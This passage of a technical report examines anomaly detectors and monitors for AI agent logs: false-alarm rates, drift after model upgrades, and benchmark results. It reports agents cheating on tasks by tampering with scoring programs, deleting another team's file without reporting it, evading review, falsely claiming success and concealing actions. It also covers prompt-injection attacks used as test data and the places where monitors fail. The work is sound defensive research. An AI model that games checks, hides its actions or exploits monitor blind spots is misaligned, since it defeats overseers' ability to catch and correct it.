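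The multiplication is correct only if the 2 per cent refers to benign actions that the detector has already flagged. Developers may instead measure a reviewer on ordinary benign actions, which are easier to judge. If the two stages' errors are correlated, the product is then too low. In general, for false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, both measured on all benign actions, and a correlation ρ between the errors,

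combined rate = *f*₁*f*₂ + ρ √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) *f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

If the detector has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and the reviewer has one of 2 per cent, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises the combined rate from 0.02 to 0.16 per cent, or about 1,600 false alerts a day. In the worst case, the reviewer confirms every false alert and the combined rate is 1 per cent.

The two stages' errors are likely to be correlated when both stages use the same evidence. If neither has a record of an agent's new assignment, both will treat the agent's first use of an administrator's login as unusual. Giving the second stage separate information therefore matters more than using a different type of model.

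A benign shift also increases the reviewer's workload. If the detector's false-positive rate rises to 10 per cent, the reviewer has to read 100,000 harmless actions a day. Even if it still wrongly confirms only 2 per cent of them, it will produce 2,000 false alerts a day.

Anthropic uses two stages to check the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons at length about any action the first flags. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real requests. It missed 17 per cent of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial data leaks. Because the two stages were measured together,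 these figures already account for any correlation between their errors. But the first stage is a language model, so the figures do not show how an autoencoder would perform in its place.

People may be worse reviewers than models. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the planted dangerous commands, while the automatic checker caught 89 per cent. Most of what the testers saw was routine, so analysts who receive only flagged actions might do better. But if analysts confirmed only 13.6 per cent of true alerts, their review would cut a detector's recall from 90 per cent to 12 per cent.

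Missed cases are also difficult to count. OpenAI has a language model read the sessions of its internal coding agents and sends only the worrying ones to people. LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations had moderate alerts for human review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how much misconduct its monitor misses in real traffic.

### Using false alarms as training data

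The security company Sophos found a different use for a detector with too many false alarms. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron describe trying to find malicious commands among about 50 million distinct command lines a day. They used three anomaly detectors, one based on principal component analysis reconstruction error. After removing near-duplicates, they had OpenAI's o3-mini model label each anomaly as benign or malicious. When analysts checked a week of results, nearly all the benign labels were correct.

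The anomalies proved most useful as examples of unusual but harmless commands. Sophos's supervised classifier had learned mainly from common, simple commands, so it tended to mistake complicated administrative work for attacks. Gelman and Bergeron added the benign anomalies to its training data and retested it on expert-labelled commands from real security incidents.

| Training data | AUROC, incident test | AUROC, following three weeks |
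|---|---|---|
| Existing data from several sources | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| With anomalies from all commands | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| With anomalies from a daily sample of 4 million | 0.806 | 0.999 |

The classifiers performed almost equally in the test on the following three weeks but differed widely in the incident test. The gain also depended on the original data. For a classifier trained on labels from simple text-matching rules, the full set of anomalies raised the incident AUROC only from 0.707 to 0.769, and the smaller set barely changed it.

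Gelman and Bergeron say that the added data greatly reduced false positives, but they publish only AUROC values, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Their classifier also needs examples of malicious commands, which Sophos has from customer investigations and test systems. An operator of AI agents usually lacks such examples, but could still add the false alarms that reviewers dismiss to the next benign training set. That set would then include more of the rare legitimate work that autoencoders reconstruct poorly.

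## How the normal behaviour of AI agents changes

The more often an agent's normal behaviour changes, the more often an operator has to recalibrate or retrain the detector. New work and new software change an agent's log, as they do a server's. An agent's log can also change when a provider replaces the underlying language model, which can happen overnight, or when someone edits the agent's written instructions, since changing one sentence can alter every session.

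### What changes an agent's log

| Change | What the log shows | Features most affected |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Different commands, in a different order, for the same task | Potentially all |
| Edited system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | More or fewer steps, longer or shorter messages | Counts, times, text |
| Added or renamed tool | A name absent from training, and fewer calls to the tool it replaces | Tool counts, order |
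| New kind of task | Familiar tools in new proportions, on new files | Combinations of counts, arguments |
| Different users | Other requests and permissions, longer or shorter waits for approval | Arguments, times |
| Accumulated memory | Fewer searches, more reads of the agent's own notes | Counts, order |
| Altered website or API (an interface between programs) | Errors, retries, results of a new size | Results, times, repeated calls |

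In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents on software-repair tasks. They compared the same model in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its calls. Claude Opus 4.7 used a dedicated file-reading tool for 5.5 per cent of its reads in a general-purpose harness and 90.5 per cent in Claude Code. An operator who switched between these harnesses would see most reads logged under a different tool name.

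New tasks change how agents divide their steps among different kinds of action. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, compared two models on two sets of bug fixes. On the set that required more code, both models spent a larger share of their steps on editing and a smaller share on tests they had written themselves.

Users change as well. According to The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. This removes the pauses for human approval from the log, so the times between calls could drift just because users gain experience. New users also keep arriving. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding agents at work has more than doubled since late 2025.

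Memory tends to change an agent's behaviour gradually. The report-repairing agent might need three queries to find the customer table in its first week, then save the location in a note and skip those queries from then on. Changes to an outside service can also alter the agent's behaviour, and they can come without warning. If a database starts to return results in pages of 50 rows, a request for 500 rows becomes ten calls, although the agent is doing the same job.

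### One coding agent through a model upgrade

A company might run a coding agent on Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose harness and then upgrade the model. Badertdinov and Golubev ran four successive versions of Opus on the same 110 tasks in one such harness.

| Average | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Actions that read files | 32.3% | 28.4% | 25.8% | 27.8% |
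| Actions that change files | 12.7% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| Reads that use "sed -n" | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Test runs that use the quiet option | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% |

To fix a faulty date in a 900-line file, the agent on Opus 4.6 might open the whole file, edit it and run the tests with a full report. On Opus 4.7, it might use "sed -n" to print only lines 300 to 360, make the same edit and ask for a short test summary. The commands and the length of their output would then differ between the two models.

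The effect of this change on a detector depends on how it encodes reads. The averages imply roughly 14 ordinary reads and one "sed" read per run on Opus 4.6, and five ordinary reads and seven "sed" reads on Opus 4.7. If a detector counts all reads together, the total falls modestly, from 15 to 12. But suppose a linear autoencoder counts the two kinds separately and has learned that they occur in the proportion 14 to 1. It would reconstruct the pair (5, 7) as about (5.5, 0.4), for a score of 44. A run on Opus 4.6 with 14 ordinary reads and three "sed" reads would score about 4.

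The next upgrades changed other features. From Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the number of actions fell by 22 per cent while the reading commands barely changed. Opus 5 then brought the number of actions back to the level of Opus 4.6, so an old limit on session length might fit again even though an old baseline of commands would not. OpenAI's models also changed irregularly. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both took about 24 actions per run at medium reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts), but the share of reads using "sed -n" rose from 54 to 87 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol took only 12.8 actions. An operator could not have predicted from one upgrade which features the next would change.

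Chance variation between runs does not explain such differences. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of models that shared a harness and solved nearly the same share of tasks. In 58 pairs, the models differed clearly on at least three of six measures of how they worked. When they split repeated runs of one model into two halves, the halves differed that much in only 0.8 per cent of cases.

These figures are averages over many tasks, but a detector scores one session at a time. Two models with different averages can still produce many similar sessions. The tasks also came from a single benchmark, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary work.

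The order of steps also changes from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of one benchmark's tasks in different ways. Opus ran the project's existing tests mostly in the second half of its work, while Gemini wrote its own small tests throughout and ran the existing ones only at the end. A detector trained to predict the next step in one model's sessions would probably make more errors on the other's.

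An agent's action log can reveal which model produced it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents six short tasks designed to expose differences between models, such as how they recover from a failed command. From the actions alone, they correctly identified which of 24 models was in use in 91 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the harness. Models would probably be harder to tell apart during ordinary work, but a detector sensitive enough to catch subtle misconduct may well also flag a switch to a new model.

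Swapping the model does not always change an agent's behaviour much. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) gave three models the same small set of actions for coding tasks, and their typical action sequences were mostly alike. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) moved an agent's persona, memory and rules between three open-weight models and ran 5,760 tests of compliance with regulations. Only some of the swaps changed the agent's decisions significantly. All the models' self-reports indicated full compliance, so an operator would have had to compare actions under the old and new models to find the difference.

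### Changes without a new model name

An operator who starts a new baseline only at announced upgrades will miss other changes in the agent's behaviour. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays. According to LeadDev, a bug on 26 March made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and on 16 April a new instruction limited its text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights did not change during these events.

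Changing a single setting can alter an agent's behaviour as much as an upgrade. In Badertdinov and Golubev's tests of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the average run had 35.5 actions at medium effort and 39.8 at high effort. Across all effort settings, the average ranged from 31.3 to 54.4 actions. The agent checked its changes after the last edit in 13 per cent of runs at the lowest setting and 67 per cent at the highest.

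The three changes to Claude Code reached different groups of users at different times. Anthropic says the complaints therefore looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and that it could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. A detector with one threshold for all users would have had the same problem, because alerts would have risen for some groups and not others, with no single date to investigate.

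The same wording can also affect models differently. Gupta and colleagues found that a target such as "make 50+ tool calls" encouraged Claude models to investigate more, while Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached the number.

Some studies have also found signs of the unannounced model changes that agentnorm tries to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as an evaluator. The measured effect averaged 1.18 over eight repeats in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight in June. The researchers infer a silent update, which is plausible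 but unconfirmed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, but that could be chance, since a language model's output varies from run to run. All three studies examined answers rather than tool calls, so they don't show how much an action log would have changed.

### The pace of releases

Even the announced changes to models are frequent. Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In Artificial Analysis' tests, Neon took about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon, although it produced about 15 per cent more text. Neon generates text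 almost twice as fast as Carbon. A detector that uses the time between calls could therefore raise alerts even if the agent made the same calls.

AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guide for the company's cloud customers, advises collecting data for two to four weeks to establish a baseline. An operator who adopted a new model every 12 days would never finish a baseline before the model changed. Few operators need every release, and some providers let customers stay on a fixed version, so a 12-day schedule is closer to a worst case than to normal practice.

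AWS also warns that a baseline fixed at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. After an upgrade, a weekly window mixes data from the old and new models for seven days. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for monitors that compare an agent's written reasoning with a reference path. When the model changes, the operator suspends the agent, discards the reference and builds a new one in a validation run before restarting the agent. This prevents a flood of false alarms, but the agent can't do its normal work in the meantime, and the validation tasks have to resemble its real ones.

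### Why false alarms arrive together

Agents that share a model can all change their behaviour at once, which employees rarely do. *3x the speed and 60% of the cost* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on its release, Google's Neon replaced the earlier Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app. The app's users therefore moved to a new model without each choosing to. The same happens to a company's agents if they all call one model name and the provider or the company points that name at a new version.

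Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each with 50 sessions a day. Each agent changes once every 100 days, and all its sessions then raise false alerts for one day, until the operator installs a new baseline. If one agent changes each day, the company gets 50 false alerts a day. If the agents share a model and all change when it is upgraded, the company gets none for 99 days and 5,000 on the hundredth. The average false-positive rate is 1 per cent in both cases. Two analysts might be able to review 50 alerts a day but not 5,000, and on the day of the upgrade they would have to find any real misconduct among thousands of false alerts.

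The operator can limit false alerts by upgrading a few agents first. With five of the 100 agents on the new model, the first day brings 250 false alerts instead of 5,000. The other 95 provide a comparison because they work on the same day with the same outside services. If only the five upgraded agents trigger alerts, the new model is the likely cause, but if all 100 do, something else has changed.

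### Whether agents are more predictable than people

Vendors disagree about how stable an agent's normal behaviour is. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a summary that draws on Salesforce's account of its own monitoring, argues that an agent built for one purpose is more constrained than a person, so its baseline should be tighter and give fewer false alarms than a baseline of its users. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam, argues nearly the opposite. It says that people keep regular hours and use a consistent set of applications, whereas an agent may work at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds and change its pattern at any point.

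Both are vendors' claims. Salesforce's total of fewer than 30 alerts a day is not conclusive, because an operator can get 30 alerts a day from any detector by raising the threshold. According to the summary, an anomaly that appears at the user, agent and organisation levels is also almost impossible by chance. That would be true if the three levels varied independently, but a model upgrade can change all three at once.

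The survey evidence is also inconclusive. Pogorelec reports that about 72 per cent of respondents thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. Yet only about half kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76 per cent for user sign-ins. Respondents may have been thinking of other non-human accounts, such as those that run scheduled backups, which behave far more regularly than agents.

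The first view is plausible for an agent with a few tools, one kind of task and a fixed model version. The similar sequences in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* support it, as does Datadog's finding that clean runs on well-defined tasks raised no false alarms. The second view is more plausible for coding and browsing agents, which choose their own steps and often write their own commands. Salesforce stopped treating complex database queries as a warning sign because its agents write their own queries, and a query's complexity is weak evidence of intent.

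Even general agents have some stable habits, though. Badertdinov and Golubev profiled 111 combinations of model, harness and settings using eight measures, such as the share of steps spent reading files and how often the agent switched between kinds of action. They then tried to match each combination's profile on one set of software projects with its profile on a different set. The closest match was correct in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 0.9 per cent for guessing. Differences in the mix of tasks may have made matching easier, and each profile averaged many runs. Still, general agents seem to have a baseline that holds until someone changes the model, the harness or the settings.

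A narrow agent's tight baseline can also make its detector more vulnerable to such a change. Suppose a narrow agent makes an average of 10 calls per session with a standard deviation of 1, and a general agent makes an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 15. Both counts are normally distributed, and each agent's detector flags counts too far from the average in either direction, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. An upgrade then adds three calls to every session. The false-positive rate rises to 39 per cent for the narrow agent but only to 0.12 per cent for the general agent. A tight baseline helps a detector catch small amounts of misconduct, but it needs more careful maintenance.

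### Misconduct in logs assumed to be benign

The sessions used to train a detector may contain misconduct that nobody has noticed, whatever kind of agent it monitors. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives an idea of how much this can depend on the model. One of its tests measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

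The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, scored 18.6 and 8.0 per cent. These rates come from test scenarios, and an agent doing routine work in deployment may have far fewer chances to cheat. Even so, the differences are a reason not to assume that one model's logs are as clean as another's.

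Even the lowest of these rates, if it occurred in a real log, would make a strict threshold too high. Among 10,000 calibration sessions, 80 would involve cheating. If all 80 scored above every honest session, a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would flag only ten of them, and the detector would later miss about seven in eight similar sessions. At 62.8 per cent, most sessions would involve cheating, and a model trained on the log could learn cheating as normal behaviour.

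Real logs contain misconduct too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to review real coding sessions. It found severe evasion of review in just under 2 per cent of them, and severe false claims of success in about as many. These rates depend on the reviewing model's judgment and should not serve as estimates for other kinds of agent. But they are high enough that an operator cannot assume an unreviewed log is benign.

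A quick review may also miss misconduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to conceal something. The list covers only known incidents, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are, but it suggests that looking for openly suspicious sessions will not remove all the contamination.

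Agents that share records can spread misconduct to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it still cheated. A log from such a system could hold many copies of the same misconduct, which is the form of contamination that damaged Facade most.

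How an operator should check the training data depends on whether misconduct is clustered by project. Suppose the data contains 100 projects of 100 sessions each, and every session in one project involves misconduct. A reviewer who reads all the sessions from ten randomly chosen projects has a 90 per cent chance of finding no misconduct. A reviewer who instead reads 1,000 sessions chosen at random from all the projects would expect to find about ten that involve misconduct.

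## What has been measured on agent logs

Most published tests of benign-only detectors on agent logs use one fixed set of sessions, so they cannot show what happens to the false-positive rate when legitimate work changes. The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in which researchers altered a working team of agents and measured the rate before and after.

### Adding one tool to a trip planner

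In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. It uses three autoencoders. The first reconstructs 35 measures of how each agent ran, such as its running time, the amount of text it processed and the number of different tools it used. The second reconstructs sentence embeddings of what the agents wrote. The third reconstructs the codes produced by the first two.

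The researchers collected more than 2,000 benign runs of each of seven applications and trained the autoencoders only on benign runs. However, they chose each threshold for the best F1 on 200 labelled runs, half of which contained failures, so an operator without examples of failures could not set thresholds this way.

One of the applications was a trip planner with three agents. The researchers reworded one agent's description without changing its meaning and, separately, gave the agents a new weather tool. The recall figures below are calculated from the published accuracy and precision, assuming that half the test runs contained failures.

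| Version of the trip planner | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | about 95% |
| One description reworded | 27% | about 90% |
| Weather tool added | 89% | about 90% |

With the weather tool, the detector flagged benign runs almost as often as failed ones, so its alerts barely helped distinguish the two. In a fleet with 5,000 benign sessions a day, daily false alerts would rise from 1,250 to 4,450.

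Rewording the description had little effect, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If each version had 100 benign runs, as in the main experiments, chance alone could produce a difference of about 12 percentage points in either direction. The rewording also left the agent's task unchanged. An edit that changes what an agent does, such as the 25-word limit that Anthropic briefly placed on Claude Code's text between tool calls, could have a much larger effect.

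Solomon and colleagues conclude that a new tool requires retraining the detector. They measured performance only at the old threshold, so their results don't show whether a new threshold might have been enough. By the limits used earlier for the cloud detectors, a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 89 per cent are compatible with any AUROC from 0.10 to 0.91. The detector could have lost all ability to rank failed runs above benign ones, or the scores of both could have risen together, which a new threshold could correct.

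Retraining takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, or a little over an hour without one, but collecting the data could take much longer. An agent with 50 runs a day would need 40 days to produce 2,000 benign runs with the new tool. Fewer runs might be enough, since Solomon and colleagues say the amount needed depends on the application and the size of the change.

The experiment also started from a very high false-positive rate, 25 per cent. If benign scores are normally distributed and the new tool raised them all by the same amount, the rise from 25 to 89 per cent corresponds to a shift of 1.9 standard deviations. With a stricter threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the same shift would raise the rate to about 12 per cent. The real figure could be quite different, because it depends on the upper tail of the scores.

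### False alarms before anything changes

Even without distribution shift, LumiMAS had an average false-positive rate of 26.7 per cent. The next table compares its combined autoencoder with LogBERT and a GPT-4o judge. LogBERT is also trained only on benign logs. It hides some events in a log and predicts them from the rest. The judge, an OpenAI model, checks each agent's input and output for problems.

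| Failure | LumiMAS, recall | LumiMAS, false-positive rate | LogBERT, false-positive rate | Judge, recall | Judge, false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 41% | 21% | 6% |
| Social bias | 65% | 33% | 87% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 72% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a webpage | 94% | 6% | 5% | 97% | 87% |
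| False information in the agents' database | 61% | 65% | 40% | 89% | 30% |

The failures came from different applications, so part of the variation in false-positive rates reflects how regular each application's benign work was. The webpage attack trapped agents in a long series of useless visits, which changed the sequence of events and made the attack easy to detect. The poisoned database mainly changed the text's content. In that case, the combined autoencoder flagged benign runs slightly more often than harmful ones, while the text-only autoencoder had a false-positive rate of 28 per cent and a recall of 71 per cent.

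LogBERT's false-positive rate also varied widely in the test with invented facts, with a standard deviation of 52 percentage points over five training runs. Some of the models must therefore have flagged nearly every benign run and others hardly any, although all five were trained on the same application.

The language-model judge had a higher false-positive rate than LumiMAS for both kinds of malicious instruction, and it was far slower. LumiMAS took an average of 0.06 seconds per decision, while the fastest method that used a language model took more than eight seconds. Solomon and colleagues also had a language model review LumiMAS's alerts, which cut the false-positive rate by about 60 per cent on average.

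### Trajectory Guard

Advani's Trajectory Guard had a much lower false-positive rate, but on easier material. Advani trained the recurrent autoencoder on 5,752 good sequences of steps from two public datasets, neither of which is a log from an agent in everyday use. Galileo contains plain-language commands from fields such as banking and telecommunications, and AgentAlign contains structured tool calls.

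Training the model to match sequences to tasks, in addition to reconstructing them, raised its F1 on validation data from 0.75 to 0.92. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting one to three out-of-place steps into good sequences. In one example, the agent closes the music app halfway through a search for new music.

The main test had 1,000 good sequences and 836 altered ones. The paper reports precision and recall but not false-positive rates. Multiplying the result of the formula used for the cloud detectors by the ratio of altered to good sequences gives those rates. For Trajectory Guard, with a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.94, the rate is 0.91 × 0.06 / 0.94 × 836 / 1,000, or about 5 per cent.

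| Detector | F1 | Recall | Calculated false-positive rate | Time per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 91% | 5% | 32 ms |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | 57% | 8% | – |
| One-class SVM | 0.55 | 71% | 73% | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 70% | 78% | under 1 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 98% | 6% | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.92 | 97% | 10% | 735 ms |
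| DeepSeek v3.2 as judge | 0.85 | 94% | 23% | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.81 | 82% | 17% | 892 ms |

The one-class SVM and the isolation forest did no better than chance, flagging good sequences at least as often as altered ones. Flagging every sequence would have given a higher F1, 0.63. The variational autoencoder raised few false alarms but missed 43 per cent of the anomalies. These three detectors received only the average embedding of each sequence's steps, which can hide a single bad step, so the comparison does not show how well they would perform with a better encoding.

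Trajectory Guard's false-positive rate was close to that of the best judge, Gemini, but Gemini caught more anomalies. Trajectory Guard was about 17 times as fast as the quickest judge. Even on an ordinary processor, it took 161 milliseconds, less than a third of that judge's time.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent per session would mean 250 false alerts a day in the fleet of 5,000 sessions. The rate is this high partly because Advani chose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set where half the sequences were anomalies, also generated by GPT-5. Real misconduct is far rarer, so an operator would want a stricter threshold, but the paper does not report recall at a stricter setting.

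The results also suggest that a change in the mix of benign work could raise the rate. By the same formula, the false-positive rate was between 9 and 10 per cent on Galileo's sequences and about 4 per cent on AgentAlign's. If a company's work shifted from sequences like AgentAlign's to sequences like Galileo's, its false-positive rate would more than double, even if the detector had seen both kinds in training and neither kind had changed.

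The detector also did worse on longer sequences. F1 was 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with 11 or more, and precision fell once sequences exceeded 10 steps. An agent that takes on longer jobs would therefore probably raise more false alarms. Length may also have made the test easier, because inserting steps into a good sequence makes it longer, and some of the detector's success could come from detecting the extra length.

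#### External tests without benign sessions

Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on sessions from sources outside its training data. It caught 86 per cent of 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92 per cent of 184 failures from Who&When, a collection of multi-agent logs. Neither test set included benign sessions, so the tests could not measure false positives, and a detector that flagged every unfamiliar session would have scored 100 per cent on both.

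The sessions came from new agents with new tools, so the detector may have recognised the attacks, or it may have flagged everything from these agents as anomalous, as LumiMAS did after its trip planner got a weather tool. A later study used 605 benign sessions from RAS-Eval. Scoring those at the original threshold would show which explanation is right.

### A benchmark with five models

The least encouraging results for autoencoders come from *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles. The agents pick out the real clue among fakes, solve a mathematics or coding problem, and apply the answer to an instrument such as a clock. Every action has a known correct result, so a program can label each one automatically. The researchers ran the same 200 rooms with five language models and compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about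 a fifth of which were wrong.

| Detector | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Correct actions only | 0.511 |
| Deep SVDD | Correct actions only | 0.592 |
| One-class SVM | Correct actions only | 0.600 |
| DOMINANT | Correct actions only | 0.702 |
| BlindGuard | Correct actions only | 0.415 |
| XGBoost | Labelled correct and wrong actions | 0.878 |

The autoencoder did not do significantly better than random guessing. DOMINANT, which did best without labelled errors, also works by reconstruction, but it rebuilds a graph of the agents and their messages. Its design assumes that reconstruction filters out anomalous patterns, according to *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). GUARDIAN, a detector described in *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), likewise compresses and rebuilds the graph of a whole multi-agent system. BlindGuard also uses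 a graph, but it tended to rank correct actions as more anomalous than wrong ones.

These anomalies were mistakes rather than misconduct, so the results are limited evidence about security. A wrong sum can involve the same tool, amount of text and confident tone as a right one. An agent that opens a password file leaves different traces in the log, which an autoencoder might detect better.

The test may also have been too easy because Ma and colleagues assigned individual actions to the training and test sets at random, so actions from one session could end up in both. The models also failed at different rates, from 11 per cent of actions for Claude Opus 4.8 to 32 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 in the full dataset, so a detector could do better than chance just by identifying which model took the action.

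The researchers set each of the benchmark's thresholds so that the number of alerts equalled the number of wrong actions in the test. The autoencoder's published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 15 per cent. Because these thresholds, like MAGIC's in the host tests, were chosen using the test data, the results are weak evidence about false alarms in use and don't show whether an older threshold would still work.

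#### The missing test of a model upgrade

Ma and colleagues reported results separately for each language model. Detection was generally easier on DeepSeek-R1's actions and harder on those of the GPT models. One language-model detector's AUROC varied by nearly 0.38 depending on which model produced the actions. But the detectors were trained on actions from all five models, so none was tested on a model absent from its training data.

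The same data would allow a good test of how a model upgrade affects the false-positive rate. Researchers could train a detector on correct actions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, fix a threshold on other correct actions by that model, and count the false alarms on correct actions by Claude Opus 4.8. Both models worked in the same rooms, so the tasks would not have changed. The training and test sets would need to come from different rooms so that the detector could not memorise the puzzles.

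Solomon and colleagues also had suitable data, since they ran the trip planner on both GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's o3-mini, but they fitted a separate detector to each model. No one appears to have published a test that fixes a benign-only detector's threshold on one model's agent logs and measures its false-positive rate on the next model's, or that follows a fixed threshold through months of real use.

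### Classifiers that have seen attacks

Some studies have tested detectors on new tasks, but those detectors were classifiers trained on labelled attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) examines agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. An MCP log contains the name of each tool, the arguments the agent sent and the response it received.

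His main data were the 605 benign sessions from RAS-Eval and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks. The attacks altered the tool calls' arguments, the responses or both. He compared classifiers given only metadata (the tool's name, the length of the response and a number derived from the arguments) with classifiers given sentence embeddings of the arguments and responses.

He also split the sessions in two ways. A random split can put sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. A task-disjoint split puts all of a task's sessions in the same set, so the classifier is tested only on tasks that were not in its training data. The table gives the AUROC of one type of graph network.

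| Input | Random split | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With metadata, the classifier had largely learned which tools belonged to which task, so it ranked attacks above benign sessions less reliably on new tasks. At an AUROC of 0.640, any threshold that caught 90 per cent of the attacks would have to flag at least 29 per cent of the benign sessions. Content carried over to new tasks much better, because the attacks mostly changed what the agent sent or received rather than which tools it used.

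False-positive rates on unseen tasks were still high. GraphSAGE, the graph network with the highest AUROC, flagged 10.7 per cent of benign sessions and caught 76.9 per cent of attacks. XGBoost, which ignored the graph and used summaries of the embeddings, flagged 7.1 per cent of benign sessions and caught 92.7 per cent of attacks. Zavrak does not give false-positive rates for the random split, so it is unclear how many of these false alarms came from the change of task.

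The results may also be too favourable. The benign sessions came from eight language models, but the attacked ones all came from one, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify that model among benign sessions, but he did not rule out that its writing style helped the content classifiers. This is a serious concern because an agent's actions alone can often reveal which model produced them.

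In one part of the study, Zavrak first trained a graph network on benign sessions alone, making two altered copies of each session and teaching the network to encode them similarly. He then continued the training with labelled attacks and compared the result with a network that had skipped the benign-only stage.

| Share of labels used | AUROC with benign pre-training | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
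| 5% | 0.556 | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.800 |
| 50% | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 100% | 0.939 | 0.944 |

Contrastive pre-training on benign sessions brought no reliable gain, and with few labels the pre-trained network did worse than one without pre-training. The network apparently learned little from normal work that helped it recognise attacks on these agents, though an autoencoder might learn something different from the same sessions.

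#### Where the 66.7 per cent figure comes from

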